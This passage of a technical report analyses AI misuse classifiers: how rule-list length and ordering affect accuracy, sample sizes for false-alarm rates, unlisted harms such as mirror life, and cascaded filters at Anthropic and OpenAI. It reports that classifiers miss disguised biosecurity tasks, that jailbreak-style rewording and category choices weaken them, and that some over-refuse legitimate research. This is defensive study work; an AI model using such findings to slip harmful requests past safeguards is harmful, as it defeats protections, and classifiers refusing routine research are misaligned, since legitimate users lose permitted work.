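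An operator who deletes a rule may therefore find that the classifier keeps enforcing it. The comparison between models is rough, though. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9 with the full lists, compared with 56.6 for DynaGuard-8B, and a model that tends to answer "safe" can appear responsive in this test without applying the rules closely.

This result makes the effect of a longer list harder to predict. If a classifier's verdicts come mostly from its training, extra rules may cause few false alarms but also catch few violations. An operator who measured only false alarms could conclude that a new rule works well when it doesn't affect the classifier's verdicts.

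Li and colleagues then reordered the rules without changing any of them. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after, and how consistent its verdicts were across orderings.

| Model | Original order | Reordered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

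DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4. The gain is as bad a sign as the loss, because the order of the rules carries no information in this test. This sensitivity to order also means that an operator who adds a rule at the top of a list and sees more errors can't assume the rule itself caused them, because moving the other rules down one place might have had the same effect.

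Training can reduce this sensitivity. Li and colleagues trained their model with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of four to ten rules for each example. They then tested it on DynaBench, where lists average 13.8 rules and contain up to 91, and on an altered version with shuffled lists and some rules deleted. Their model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.2% on the altered version, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. Some of that difference may come from changed labels, because deleting rules turned some violations into acceptable messages. This favours models that flag fewer messages, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by six points.

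### Newer guard models and older categories

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of Llama Guard, a guard model whose category list had grown since its first version, on 23 kinds of risk drawn from Instagram's rules. The average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. For misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692, and for cybersecurity from 0.472 to 0.797. For hate speech it peaked at 0.777 in version 3 and fell to 0.734 in version 4. Results for harassment and child sexual exploitation improved only a little or unevenly.

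Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks but don't necessarily do better on common ones, and they warn developers about "risk forgetting". One would expect this if categories competed for a model's limited capacity. But the drop in performance on hate speech from version 3 to version 4 is weak evidence for that, because Meta kept the same fourteen categories.

Version 4 has a different underlying model and training data, and it handles images as well as text. It may also be more reluctant to flag some content. On examples based on the EU's data protection law, the share of violations caught fell from 60.2% in version 2 to 24.5% in version 3 and 3.4% in version 4. The drop from version 3 to version 4 is far larger than the change in hate speech scores, and a longer list can't explain it. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so the hate speech scores don't show which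 of the two got worse.

To test for competition between categories, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model on the same examples of hate speech, one with six categories and one with fourteen. If the second did worse on hate speech, the extra categories would be the likely cause.

### A test with nested lists

None of these studies added unrelated categories to one classifier's list while keeping everything else the same, and there seems to be no published test that did. The closest is *PL-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard that breaks a policy into logical rules. It compares versions of one policy, from minimal to very detailed, using the same model and messages. Compared with the minimal version, the detailed version reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest from 16.4% to 14.4% and harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%. The most detailed version brought no further improvement.

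More rules therefore helped a little here, but they described the same policy more precisely and didn't prohibit new subjects. The differences are also small. On XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, they amount to five fewer wrongful refusals and three fewer harmful answers.

An operator could test the effect of list length directly by starting with five rules and extending the list to 10, 20, 40 and 80, running the same messages through the same model each time. The harmless messages would have to be allowed under all 80 rules. Otherwise, messages prohibited by a later rule would be counted as false alarms, as profanity was in the Polish hate speech test. Each prohibited message should violate one of the first five rules, which are on every list, so that any increase in misses would come from the added rules.

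The operator should repeat the test with the rules in several random orders, and with different rules added first. Otherwise, the effect of one difficult category or an unlucky position in the list could look like an effect of length. It would also help to test the five-rule list padded with irrelevant text as long as the other 75 rules. If misses rise just as much with the padding, the length of the prompt is the problem. If they rise only with real rules, the model is probably confusing one rule with another.

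The results would be easier to interpret alongside a run in which the model judges each of the 80 rules in a separate prompt. Counting the messages flagged under at least one rule would show how much alarms accumulate for the same model and rules. Suppose the separate prompts flag 4% of harmless messages and the combined prompt flags 1%. The combined prompt would be better if it caught as many violations of the first five rules. If it caught fewer, the model might have avoided false alarms by overlooking rules.

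### How many messages the test needs

Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires a large sample. If a rule wrongly flags a share p of harmless messages, the probability of no alarms in n messages is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01%, that probability falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. An operator who runs 30,000 harmless messages without an alarm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

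The operator can test every rule on the same messages, but the confidence applies to each rule separately. To have 95% confidence in all 80 rules at once, the operator can apply the Bonferroni correction and allow each rule a 0.06% chance of passing wrongly. This raises the number of messages needed to about 74,000, none of which may set off an alarm.

A good rule can easily fail such a test. A rule with a true rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 messages without an alarm. If there is one alarm, the operator needs about 47,000 messages in total to support the same claim. Estimating the rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Tulyakov and Govindaraju cite a rule of thumb from biometrics that at least 30 errors are needed for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the estimate. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 300,000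 messages to get 30 errors.

If nearly all traffic is harmless, people need to read only the messages that the model flags with at least one of the lists, and decide which of those flags are false alarms. Prohibited messages are harder to collect, but the test needs far fewer of them. With 1,000, an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would mean about 50 more misses, which would be easy to detect by comparing the model's verdicts on the same messages with each list.

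The tests described above are too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, a difference that would matter a great deal on a service with millions of messages a day. SafePyramid has 1,000 conversations, and Feng and colleagues used 500 examples without a violation. Tests of that size can detect a false-alarm rate of several percent.

### Predicting a long list from a short one

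An operator may want to predict how a list of 80 categories would perform when only 20 have been written. Biometrics has the same problem, because a company may have to predict how well its software will search millions of people from a test on thousands. Tulyakov and Govindaraju tried to predict how often the right person would rank first in searches among about 3,000 people, using searches with only 100 wrong candidates each. They found two sources of error that work in opposite directions.

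Treating all scores as independent makes the prediction too pessimistic. Like the shuffling experiment, it mixes high scores from one search into another, which creates errors that wouldn't occur in practice.

The formula's predictions are too optimistic when it uses too few scores. Suppose it uses scores from 100 wrong candidates. If even one of them scores higher than the right person, the formula gives the right person almost no chance of beating 2,990 others, because 0.99^2990 is practically zero. If none of them does, the formula puts that chance at 100%. The prediction for 3,000 people is then just the result for 100. Tulyakov and Govindaraju estimate that the formula needs at least 30 times as many sample scores as there are people in the larger gallery. They also warn that the two errors can cancel, so a prediction may be right by accident.

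One remedy is to rescale each search's scores by their average and spread before applying the formula. This worked well for three of the four sets of scores. For one face matcher, for example, the formula then predicted 81.8%, close to the true figure of 81.1%. The exception was the other face matcher, for which it predicted 60.2% when the true figure was 77.4%.

Tulyakov and Govindaraju's own method simulates the larger search. For each test search, it finds the 30 most similar searches and draws the scores of 2,990 wrong candidates from them. Of several ways to measure similarity, comparing the second-highest wrong scores gave the best predictions. Matching on the highest wrong score would mostly reproduce the small gallery's result.

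To simulate a longer category list, the operator could start with harmless messages that a classifier has scored on 20 categories and give each one 60 more scores, borrowed from messages with a similar second-highest score. The share of messages with at least one score above the threshold would be the predicted overall false-alarm rate for 80 categories. This estimate would account for overlap between the categories' false alarms. Nobody appears to have tried this method on misuse classifiers, and Tulyakov and Govindaraju tested it only on mated searches, whereas harmless messages correspond to non-mated ones.

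A more serious difficulty is that new categories aren't drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones. The next thousand people in a police database will probably resemble the first thousand, on average. But if the first 20 categories cover weapons and violent crime and the next covers medical advice, the old scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms the new category will raise. The method could estimate the effect of adding more categories of the same kind, but not of adding one on a new subject.

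It also assumes that the old categories' scores stay the same as the list grows. This holds when each category has a separate detector, or when a classifier that reads the policy judges each rule in its own prompt. When the model reads the whole list at once, a new rule may change how it judges all the others, and the operator has to test the model with the full list to find out.

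## Harms that are on no list

So far, we have assumed that every message is either harmless or prohibited by a category on the list. A message can also be harmful in a way that no category covers, because the people who wrote the list overlooked it or because the danger is new. The closest situation in biometrics is a search for someone who isn't enrolled. Researchers have found several ways to recognise such searches, but a misuse classifier can't safely ignore a new harm the way a face search can usually ignore a stranger.

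### Known and unknown unknowns

Closed-set recognition assumes that every input belongs to a known class, so the software only has to pick the most likely one. Open-set recognition allows for inputs that belong to no known class. Software that recognises the staff of an office can work as a closed-set system as long as only staff walk past the camera. If visitors walk past too, it also has to recognise when a face belongs to nobody on the staff.

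Some researchers divide the kinds of input outside the known classes into known unknowns, which the developers expected and have examples of, and unknown unknowns, which they have no examples of. For a misuse classifier, harmless questions about chemistry are known unknowns if the training data includes some, while a type of fraud that nobody has tried yet is an unknown unknown.

### Ways to reject an unfamiliar input

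The simplest method is the score threshold that face searches already use. The right threshold varies with the software and the conditions of use, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*).

Walter Scheirer and colleagues developed methods based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the highest and lowest values in a sample. In a face search, one such method ranks all the scores and sets the top one aside. The next few dozen scores almost certainly belong to strangers, so the software fits a curve to them, usually a Weibull distribution. It then uses the curve to estimate how likely a stranger would be to score as high as the top match. If that is very unlikely, the person is probably enrolled.

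Suppose the best match for a blurred photograph scores 0.40 and the next scores lie between 0.25 and 0.30. The method accepts the match because its score stands out, although a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject it. If the next scores were 0.39 and 0.38, the best match would probably be a stranger. A search of thousands of people provides plenty of scores for fitting the curve, but a message checked against 14 categories provides only 14, so a misuse classifier would have to fit its curves to training messages instead.

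OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult developed for neural networks, works in that way. A network's usual final step, called softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the known classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". To use OpenMax, the developer finds each class's centre by averaging the raw scores of its correctly classified training examples, then fits an extreme value curve to the largest distances from that centre. For each new input, the software measures the distance to the centres of the highest-scoring classes. The further the input is from a class's centre, the more of that class's score the software moves to an extra class called "unknown". Softmax then includes the unknown class when it calculates the probabilities.

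Suppose a network is trained to recognize only weapons, fraud and self-harm, and gives a message raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax assigns a 98% probability to weapons. If the curve puts the message further out than 90% of the extreme weapons examples, a simplified OpenMax moves 90% of the weapons score, or 5.4, to "unknown". Softmax then assigns a 95% probability to "unknown".

Developers can also train a network on examples that belong to no known class, so that it learns to respond to them with low confidence. Pangelinan and colleagues note that a representative set of such examples is hard to assemble, since developers can't collect examples of what they haven't thought of. Misuse classifiers already get similar training from ordinary harmless messages, which in *HaloGuard 1.0* cover 17 subjects, such as education and programming. But this training teaches the classifier to treat anything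 that doesn't resemble a prohibited example as safe, and that may include a new harm.

*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post on AI safety, traces the problem to how ordinary classifiers divide up all possible inputs, including ones unlike anything in their training data. It proposes penalising a classifier for the amount of space it assigns to the known classes, so that anything far from the training examples counts as unknown by default. The post doesn't include an experiment.

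### Agreement between ten face matchers

Pangelinan and colleagues tested a method that doesn't use a score threshold. They ran each search with ten face matchers and treated the person searched for as enrolled only if all ten ranked the same match first. The matchers should all rank an enrolled person's own photograph first, but should pick different strangers for someone who isn't enrolled.

The ten matchers were versions of one model, AdaFace, trained on the same data from different starting weights. The researchers searched for 2,123 men from a collection of police photographs, with and without each man's earlier photographs in the gallery. Five galleries held between 2,500 and 12,500 people, with two photographs of each person. Four more held 12,926 people, with one to four photographs of each. The search images were the originals, blurred copies, or copies reduced to 18 × 18 or 14 ×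 14 pixels. The nine galleries and four levels of image quality made 36 conditions.

The researchers compared agreement with a fixed threshold and an ideal one. They chose the fixed threshold, 0.495, to suit the original images and kept it for all the others. They calculated the ideal threshold for each condition to balance the two kinds of error. No real operator could do that, because it requires knowing who is enrolled. The table shows the share of men that each method classified correctly with 12,500 people in the gallery.

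| Method | Enrolled, original image | Enrolled, 18 × 18 | Enrolled, 14 × 14 | Not enrolled, original image | Not enrolled, 18 × 18 | Not enrolled, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten matchers agree | 100% | 84.3% | 33.2% | 93.9% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 89.5% | 64.1% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 65.4% |

At the fixed threshold, the system recognised 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled men from the worst images, depending on the gallery, and 23% to 45% from the blurred and 18 × 18 images. The ideal threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, mostly because of image quality, so no single value could have worked well throughout.

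On degraded images, agreement's overall accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the ideal threshold's, and agreement needed no adjustment. It missed more enrolled men but accepted fewer strangers. When it correctly reported that a man was enrolled, it also named the right man at least 97% of the time, compared with only 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold on the worst images.

Image quality mattered far more than gallery size. Enlarging the gallery from 2,500 people to 12,500 lowered the share of enrolled men recognised by agreement among the matchers from 91.4% to 84.3% at 18 × 18 pixels, and from 46.3% to 33.2% at 14 × 14. In the gallery of 12,500, reducing the original images to 14 × 14 pixels lowered that share from 100% to 33.2%. But the largest of these galleries was only five times the size of the smallest, and NIST's gallery holds 12 million people, almost a thousand times as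 many as the largest. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that in a much larger gallery, all ten matchers might return the same lookalike more often.

Matchers agreed on a wrong person fairly often, even with original images. In searches of 12,500 people for a man who wasn't enrolled, two matchers picked the same stranger about 35% of the time, and all ten did so about 6% of the time. Two matchers picking at random would have agreed once in 12,500 searches. Requiring more matchers to agree therefore helps to reject strangers, but it also makes agreement less likely for people who are enrolled. At 14 × 14 pixels, two matchers agreed on 57% of enrolled men, and ten agreed on only 33%.

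Matchers with different designs or training data might share fewer mistakes, but the researchers haven't tested this. All the men in the experiment were Black. The researchers also degraded good photographs artificially, whereas real surveillance images often combine several problems.

### Why a new harm differs from a stranger

A message that matches no prohibited category may be harmless, or it may involve a harm that nobody has listed, and the two call for opposite responses. A watch-list search is different because it is only meant to find people on the list, so the operator can usually let a person go when there is no match.

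Even a perfect classifier for the listed categories can't separate unlisted harms from harmless messages. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which a thousand fall under listed categories, ten involve a harm that isn't on the list, and the rest are harmless. The classifier would flag the thousand and find no match for the other 999,000. If the operator allows all of those, the ten harmful messages get through, and if the operator blocks them all, the service stops working.

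An operator could also model harmless subjects and select messages that resemble neither the prohibited nor the harmless examples. If this method selected half of the new harms and 1% of the harmless messages, it would select five harmful messages a day and almost 10,000 harmless ones. That might be useful for choosing messages to study, but blocking every selected message would block about 2,000 harmless messages for each harmful one.

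Open-set methods could miss many new harms, because they measure how unfamiliar an input is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A harm can be new to the people who write the rules even when the request looks ordinary. For example, a request about a newly discovered danger in biochemistry may use the same words as a student's question.

### Tests with categories removed

Researchers can simulate a new harm by training a classifier without examples of a known one. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this by removing every example of four randomly chosen subjects from the training data. The classifier gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe, so its task stayed the same.

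| Subject | F1 after training on all subjects | F1 after training without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier recognised three of the four subjects about as well without training examples of them as with them, probably because similar harms remained in the training data, such as false information that causes material harm, which is close to disinformation. Copyright violations have less in common with the other subjects, since a request to reproduce a novel contains nothing violent, hateful or deceptive. A new harm that resembles old ones may therefore be much easier to catch than one that doesn't, though four subjects are too few to establish this. A system with a separate detector for each category might do worse, because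 no detector would be trained to recognise harm in general.

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice that a harm is missing from the list. The researchers deleted half of the categories at random and had each model decide whether examples of harmful text and images fitted any remaining category. Across seven sets of examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 between 15 and 43, and GPT-4o mini between 32 and 57. Both tended to force examples into a category still on the list. ProGuard-7B, which the researchers had trained on lists with missing categories, scored between 57 and 68.

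Even the best of these scores may not mean much. If half of the examples were off the list and F1 measured how well a model found them, a model that always answered "not on the list" would score about 67. Every example was also harmful, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell an unlisted harm from a harmless message. If a model puts a new harm in the wrong category, the operator may still block it but may not learn that the list has a gap.

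### Mirror life and disguised biology tasks

Mirror life is a recent example of a danger that scientists identified before it had an official category. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. *Can Large Language Models Identify Novel Threats*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that scientists warned against further research on mirror life in 2024, but it still has no official classification as a weapon of mass destruction. Safety systems often follow legal categories, so a model might answer a dangerous question about mirror life even though it refuses similar questions about a recognised chemical weapon.

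The post suggests six ways a model might still recognise a dangerous request about mirror life. It could react to alarming words, match the request to a related category such as biological weapons, or infer that an answer would lead to harm. It could also distinguish practical instructions from general knowledge, or treat signs of expertise in the question as a warning. Finally, it could identify an innocent-looking question as a step towards something dangerous, which requires a good understanding of the science. These are hypotheses for planned experiments, so they don't establish how often models miss such requests.

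LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes an August 2026 test of a familiar kind of danger that was hard to recognise in the particular tasks. The company, which makes software for biologists, gave six open classifiers 33 tasks with a hidden biosecurity risk and 40 routine research tasks, all with their data files. Each classifier judged every task three times, and LatchBio used the majority verdict. Mistral's Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also received a written biosecurity policy, while the other four used their own category lists.

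| Classifier | Dangerous tasks flagged | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A classifier that flagged tasks at random would have about the same rate in both columns. Of these four, only Llama Guard 4 flagged a larger share of the dangerous tasks than of the routine ones, and it refused more than half of the legitimate research. Changing Shieldstral's threshold couldn't have helped much, because its average violation score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for dangerous ones.

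Llama Guard 4 also tended to flag dangerous tasks for the wrong reason. It applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to routine tasks and only 3 times to dangerous ones. It flagged dangerous tasks mainly as "code interpreter abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. An operator who switched off that category because their service doesn't run code could unknowingly lose most of the protection against these tasks.

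LatchBio used only 33 dangerous tasks, so each one counts for three percentage points. It also chose tasks whose danger was disguised, so the results don't show how well the classifiers recognise openly dangerous requests, or what a company's full set of safeguards would catch. They do suggest that adding a category achieves little if the classifier lacks the expertise to recognise a violation.

### Specialised filters and general models

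A general language model may have more of that expertise than a small filter. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA that compares the two. It contains 990 direct prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions made with three families of jailbreak (techniques for getting a request past safeguards).

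The general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts counted for half of the score, catching direct harmful prompts for a quarter, and catching disguised harmful prompts for a quarter.

The general models did better overall than the specialised filters. Two filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct harmful prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware. Some filters reacted to the form of a jailbreak and flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was written as one. The comparison is partly unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which specialise in detecting jailbreaks, not harmful subjects. But Llama Guard 4, which specialises in harmful subjects, also did worse than the general models on direct prompts.

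The main comparison dates from January and February 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It supports asking a general model whether a message is harmful without giving it a list. It doesn't show that such a model would recognise a new harm, because all 11 kinds of harm in the comparison were familiar. LatchBio's results are less encouraging on that point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is based on a general model and reasons before it answers, classified the task as harmless in 84% of its judgments on dangerous tasks.

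### Disagreement as a reason for review

Agreement between face matchers is a sign that a person is enrolled, so disagreement between safety classifiers might be a sign that a message needs a closer look. No published study seems to have tested this idea, and it may not work as well for messages as for faces.

Face matchers that choose among 12,500 people would almost never agree by chance, but safety classifiers usually choose between two verdicts. If two classifiers each flagged a random 1% of messages, they would agree on about 98% of messages and disagree on almost 20,000 in every million, most of them harmless.

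Classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistake. If none of them has learned to recognise a new harm, they will all classify it as safe. In LatchBio's test, five of the six classifiers refused the same four routine tasks, including work on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a gene drive against malaria. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers reacted to the names of diseases and technologies. An operator who relied on agreement between classifiers would have refused all four tasks without review.

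The closest evidence is a small experiment with prompts like those in BELLS. Three general models voted on 100 prompts, and the vote caught 94% of the harmful ones. The best single model caught 90%, a difference of only two prompts if half of the 100 were harmful. The experiment tested only the combined verdict, not whether the models disagreed more often on new harms.

Category labels might be more useful than verdicts, because classifiers that choose among dozens of categories are less likely to agree by chance. To label ProGuard's training data, Yu and colleagues had three models assign each harmful example to one of 28 categories. They discarded the examples on which all three disagreed, about 7% of the total. Some of those examples may have been ambiguous, but others may have fitted no category on the list.

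To test whether disagreement between classifiers can reveal a harm that is on no list, a researcher could remove one category from the lists of several classifiers. Disagreement would be a useful signal if the classifiers then disagreed much more often about messages from that category than about harmless messages. The classifiers would also need to have learned nothing about the category in training, or the test would make a new harm look easier to notice than it is.

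### Three ways to cover unlisted harms

The simplest remedy is a catch-all category for anything harmful that the others leave out. Zaratiana and colleagues gave GLiGuard one called "Other", for emerging harms and harms specific to one service. But a classifier learns such a category from examples, which can only contain harms that somebody has already noticed. GLiGuard's training examples came from an existing collection of unsafe prompts, which GPT-4.1 sorted into the 14 categories. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, "Others" had an F1 of 79.8, the second-lowest of 14 categories, and the twelve above it all scored over 87.

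A catch-all category would probably raise more false alarms than a narrow one, because harmless messages on any subject could be mistaken for violations of it. In the earlier example, if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages and caught three of the ten new harms a day, it would still raise about 330 false alarms for each new harm it caught. Nobody seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of a catch-all category separately.

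A classifier that applies a general principle of harm has a harder task than one that checks a list, because it must judge whether an answer would give someone real help in causing serious harm. The instruction in BELLS is a very simple version of such a principle. A principle can cover a new harm as soon as it appears, but it also leads to false alarms on messages where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

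In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a collection of examples for training guard models, human annotators could label an example "Needs Caution" instead of safe or unsafe. This was the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 examples, or 13%. The developers treated all of these as safe when they trained their models. Treating them as unsafe would have raised the share of prohibited examples from 52% to 65%. Ordinary traffic should contain far fewer doubtful messages than a collection made for safety training, but an operator with only a general principle would have to decide whether to treat each one as safe or unsafe.

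The operator can also wait until somebody discovers a harm and then add a specific rule. This causes no extra false alarms before the discovery, but it provides no protection either. If the discovery took 60 days in the earlier example, 600 harmful messages would get through before then.

The operator of a policy-reading classifier such as *YuFeng-XGuard* can add a rule as soon as somebody finds an unlisted harm. HaloGuard would probably take longer to update because its developers would have to retrain it, and the new training data would cover only the parts of the harm they had described in the category list. There seem to be no published measurements of the delay for either kind of classifier. A new rule may also work poorly at first, since models in the SafePyramid test did much worse when rules used unfamiliar terms.

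An operator could combine a general principle with specific rules. The principle would flag doubtful messages for people to review, so false alarms would take up reviewers' time but wouldn't block users. When reviewers found a new harm, the operator could write a rule for it and run it on stored messages to find earlier requests, although this wouldn't undo answers the assistant had already given. The operator wouldn't have to wait for an official classification. For example, a company could have written a rule on mirror life as soon as scientists published their warning in 2024.

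## Filtering in layers

The calculations so far assume that the classifier checks each message against the whole category list and makes the final decision. Large services often split this work into steps. In a cascade, a fast first filter checks every message and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough filter, which makes the decision. In routing, a first step picks the categories that look relevant to a message, and the system checks only those. Either arrangement can reduce computation and false alarms. But if the first step makes a mistake, a prohibited message may never reach the second filter or be checked against the right category.

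### Errors in a cascade

Take a first filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and catches 98% of prohibited ones. The second filter would wrongly flag 2% and catch 95% if it checked everything. The cascade blocks a message only if both filters flag it, so if their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

overall false-alarm rate = 5% × 2% = 0.1%

share of prohibited messages caught = 98% × 95% = 93%

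Out of a million harmless messages, the first filter passes 50,000 to the second, which blocks 1,000. The second filter alone would have blocked 20,000. However, the cascade misses 7% of prohibited messages instead of 5%. Joining category detectors with "or" has the opposite effect, since each added detector brings more false alarms and fewer misses.

The false-alarm figure is probably too low. The harmless messages that reach the second filter are those the first one flagged, such as a novelist's question about poison, and many of them will be hard for the second filter to classify too. If it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless messages it receives, the overall false-alarm rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%, which is ten times the first estimate but half the rate of the second filter alone.

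Dependence between the filters affects misses much less than false alarms. If the two filters never miss the same message, the cascade misses 2% + 5% = 7%. If the second filter would also miss everything the first one misses, the cascade misses 5%. The overall false-alarm rate can be anything from zero to 2%. An operator who has tested the filters separately can therefore predict a cascade's misses quite well, but has to run the filters together to measure its false alarms.

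Biometrics companies have used cascades to search large databases. Brauckmann and Busch (2011), in *Large Scale Database Search*, describe a face search in which a very fast algorithm picks out the 10,000 best candidates, a slower one reduces them to 1,000, and so on. A weak first stage may leave out the right person, even if a later stage would have recognised them. Martin (2010), in *Biometric Identification*, a talk from L-1 Identity Solutions, gives the example of a two-stage search of 100,000 people. The first stage loses some correct matches and the second gains others, and the overall accuracy is hard to predict because the two stages' results are correlated. Martin advises measuring several parts of such a system separately as well as the whole.

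### Computing cost

The usual reason for a cascade is that a good classifier is expensive to run on every message. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing cost. They calculate the cost of a cascade as

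total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage passes on. Harmful messages are too rare to affect the total. If the first stage adds 2% to the assistant's computing cost and passes on 5% of messages to a second stage that would add 25%, the total is 2% + 1.25%, or 3.25%.

A longer category list can increase f. Suppose the first stage has an independent detector for each category, and each one wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless messages. With 14 categories, the first stage sends 5.5% of harmless messages to the second, and with 80 it sends 27%. The second stage's share of the cost rises from 1.4% to 6.9%. Users may hardly notice, because the second stage clears most of these messages. Much of the effect of a longer list is therefore a higher computing bill for the operator rather than more refusals.

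Cunningham and colleagues tested several first stages that use little compute in front of a classifier for requests about biological weapons that uses much more. The best ones cut total compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance, and some cascades did slightly better than the second classifier alone. The researchers attribute this improvement to the two stages making different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removed many messages that the second would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have rightly flagged. Their harmless test messages included many borderline ones, so the result may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

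### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic later used cascades on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The amounts of computation in the table are relative to the first design.

| Design | Traffic passed to a second stage | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
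| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | – | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | – | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic set both the single classifier in the second design and the second stage of the cascade in the third to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The cascade's first stage passed on only 10% of traffic, so if its errors had been independent of the second stage's, it should have removed about 90% of the false alarms. But refusals fell only from 0.038% with the single classifier to 0.036% with the cascade. This isn't a clean measurement, because the two designs use different underlying models and some refusals were presumably correct, but it suggests that the first stage passed on nearly everything the second would have refused.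 That fits the first stage's threshold, which Anthropic set low enough to flag the vast majority of its harmful test examples.

The benefit was mostly lower cost, and only part of the saving came from the cascade. The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

The design that needs the least computation replaces the first classifier with a probe, a very simple model that takes as input the numbers the assistant already computes internally as it processes text. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

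When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging helps most when the two scores are wrong on different messages, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious fault in the final stage but in a first stage mostly adds computation.

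Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares this system with the one from 2025. Additional computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of 87%. The drop is smaller when measured against the company's more recent version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The probe system also refuses more than the cascade of two classifiers, so Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals in exchange for an eightfold reduction in additional computing. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026.

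### OpenAI's topic filters

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, whether or not they show signs of misuse. The thresholds are set so that the classifiers miss few of these messages. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal policy-reading classifier, then judges the selected messages against a detailed list of categories.

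Recognising that a message is about biology is easier than recognising that it is dangerous, so a topic filter should miss fewer dangerous messages. But it also sends every student's question about cells to the reasoning model, which has to work through all of them. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the conversation, so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the model judges the content unsafe.

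With a topic filter, false alarms fall almost entirely on people interested in the topic. If 5% of harmless messages are about biology and the second stage wrongly flags 2% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the same as in the cascade with independent errors. But a biologist has 2% of their messages blocked, while most other users have none blocked.

A topic filter may also keep working well as the list grows, as long as the new categories fall under subjects it already covers. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent divides biology into weaponisation, high-risk dual-use research and low-risk dual-use research. Only the second stage has to tell these apart. Dividing them further wouldn't change which messages the topic filter passes on, but adding a new subject would.

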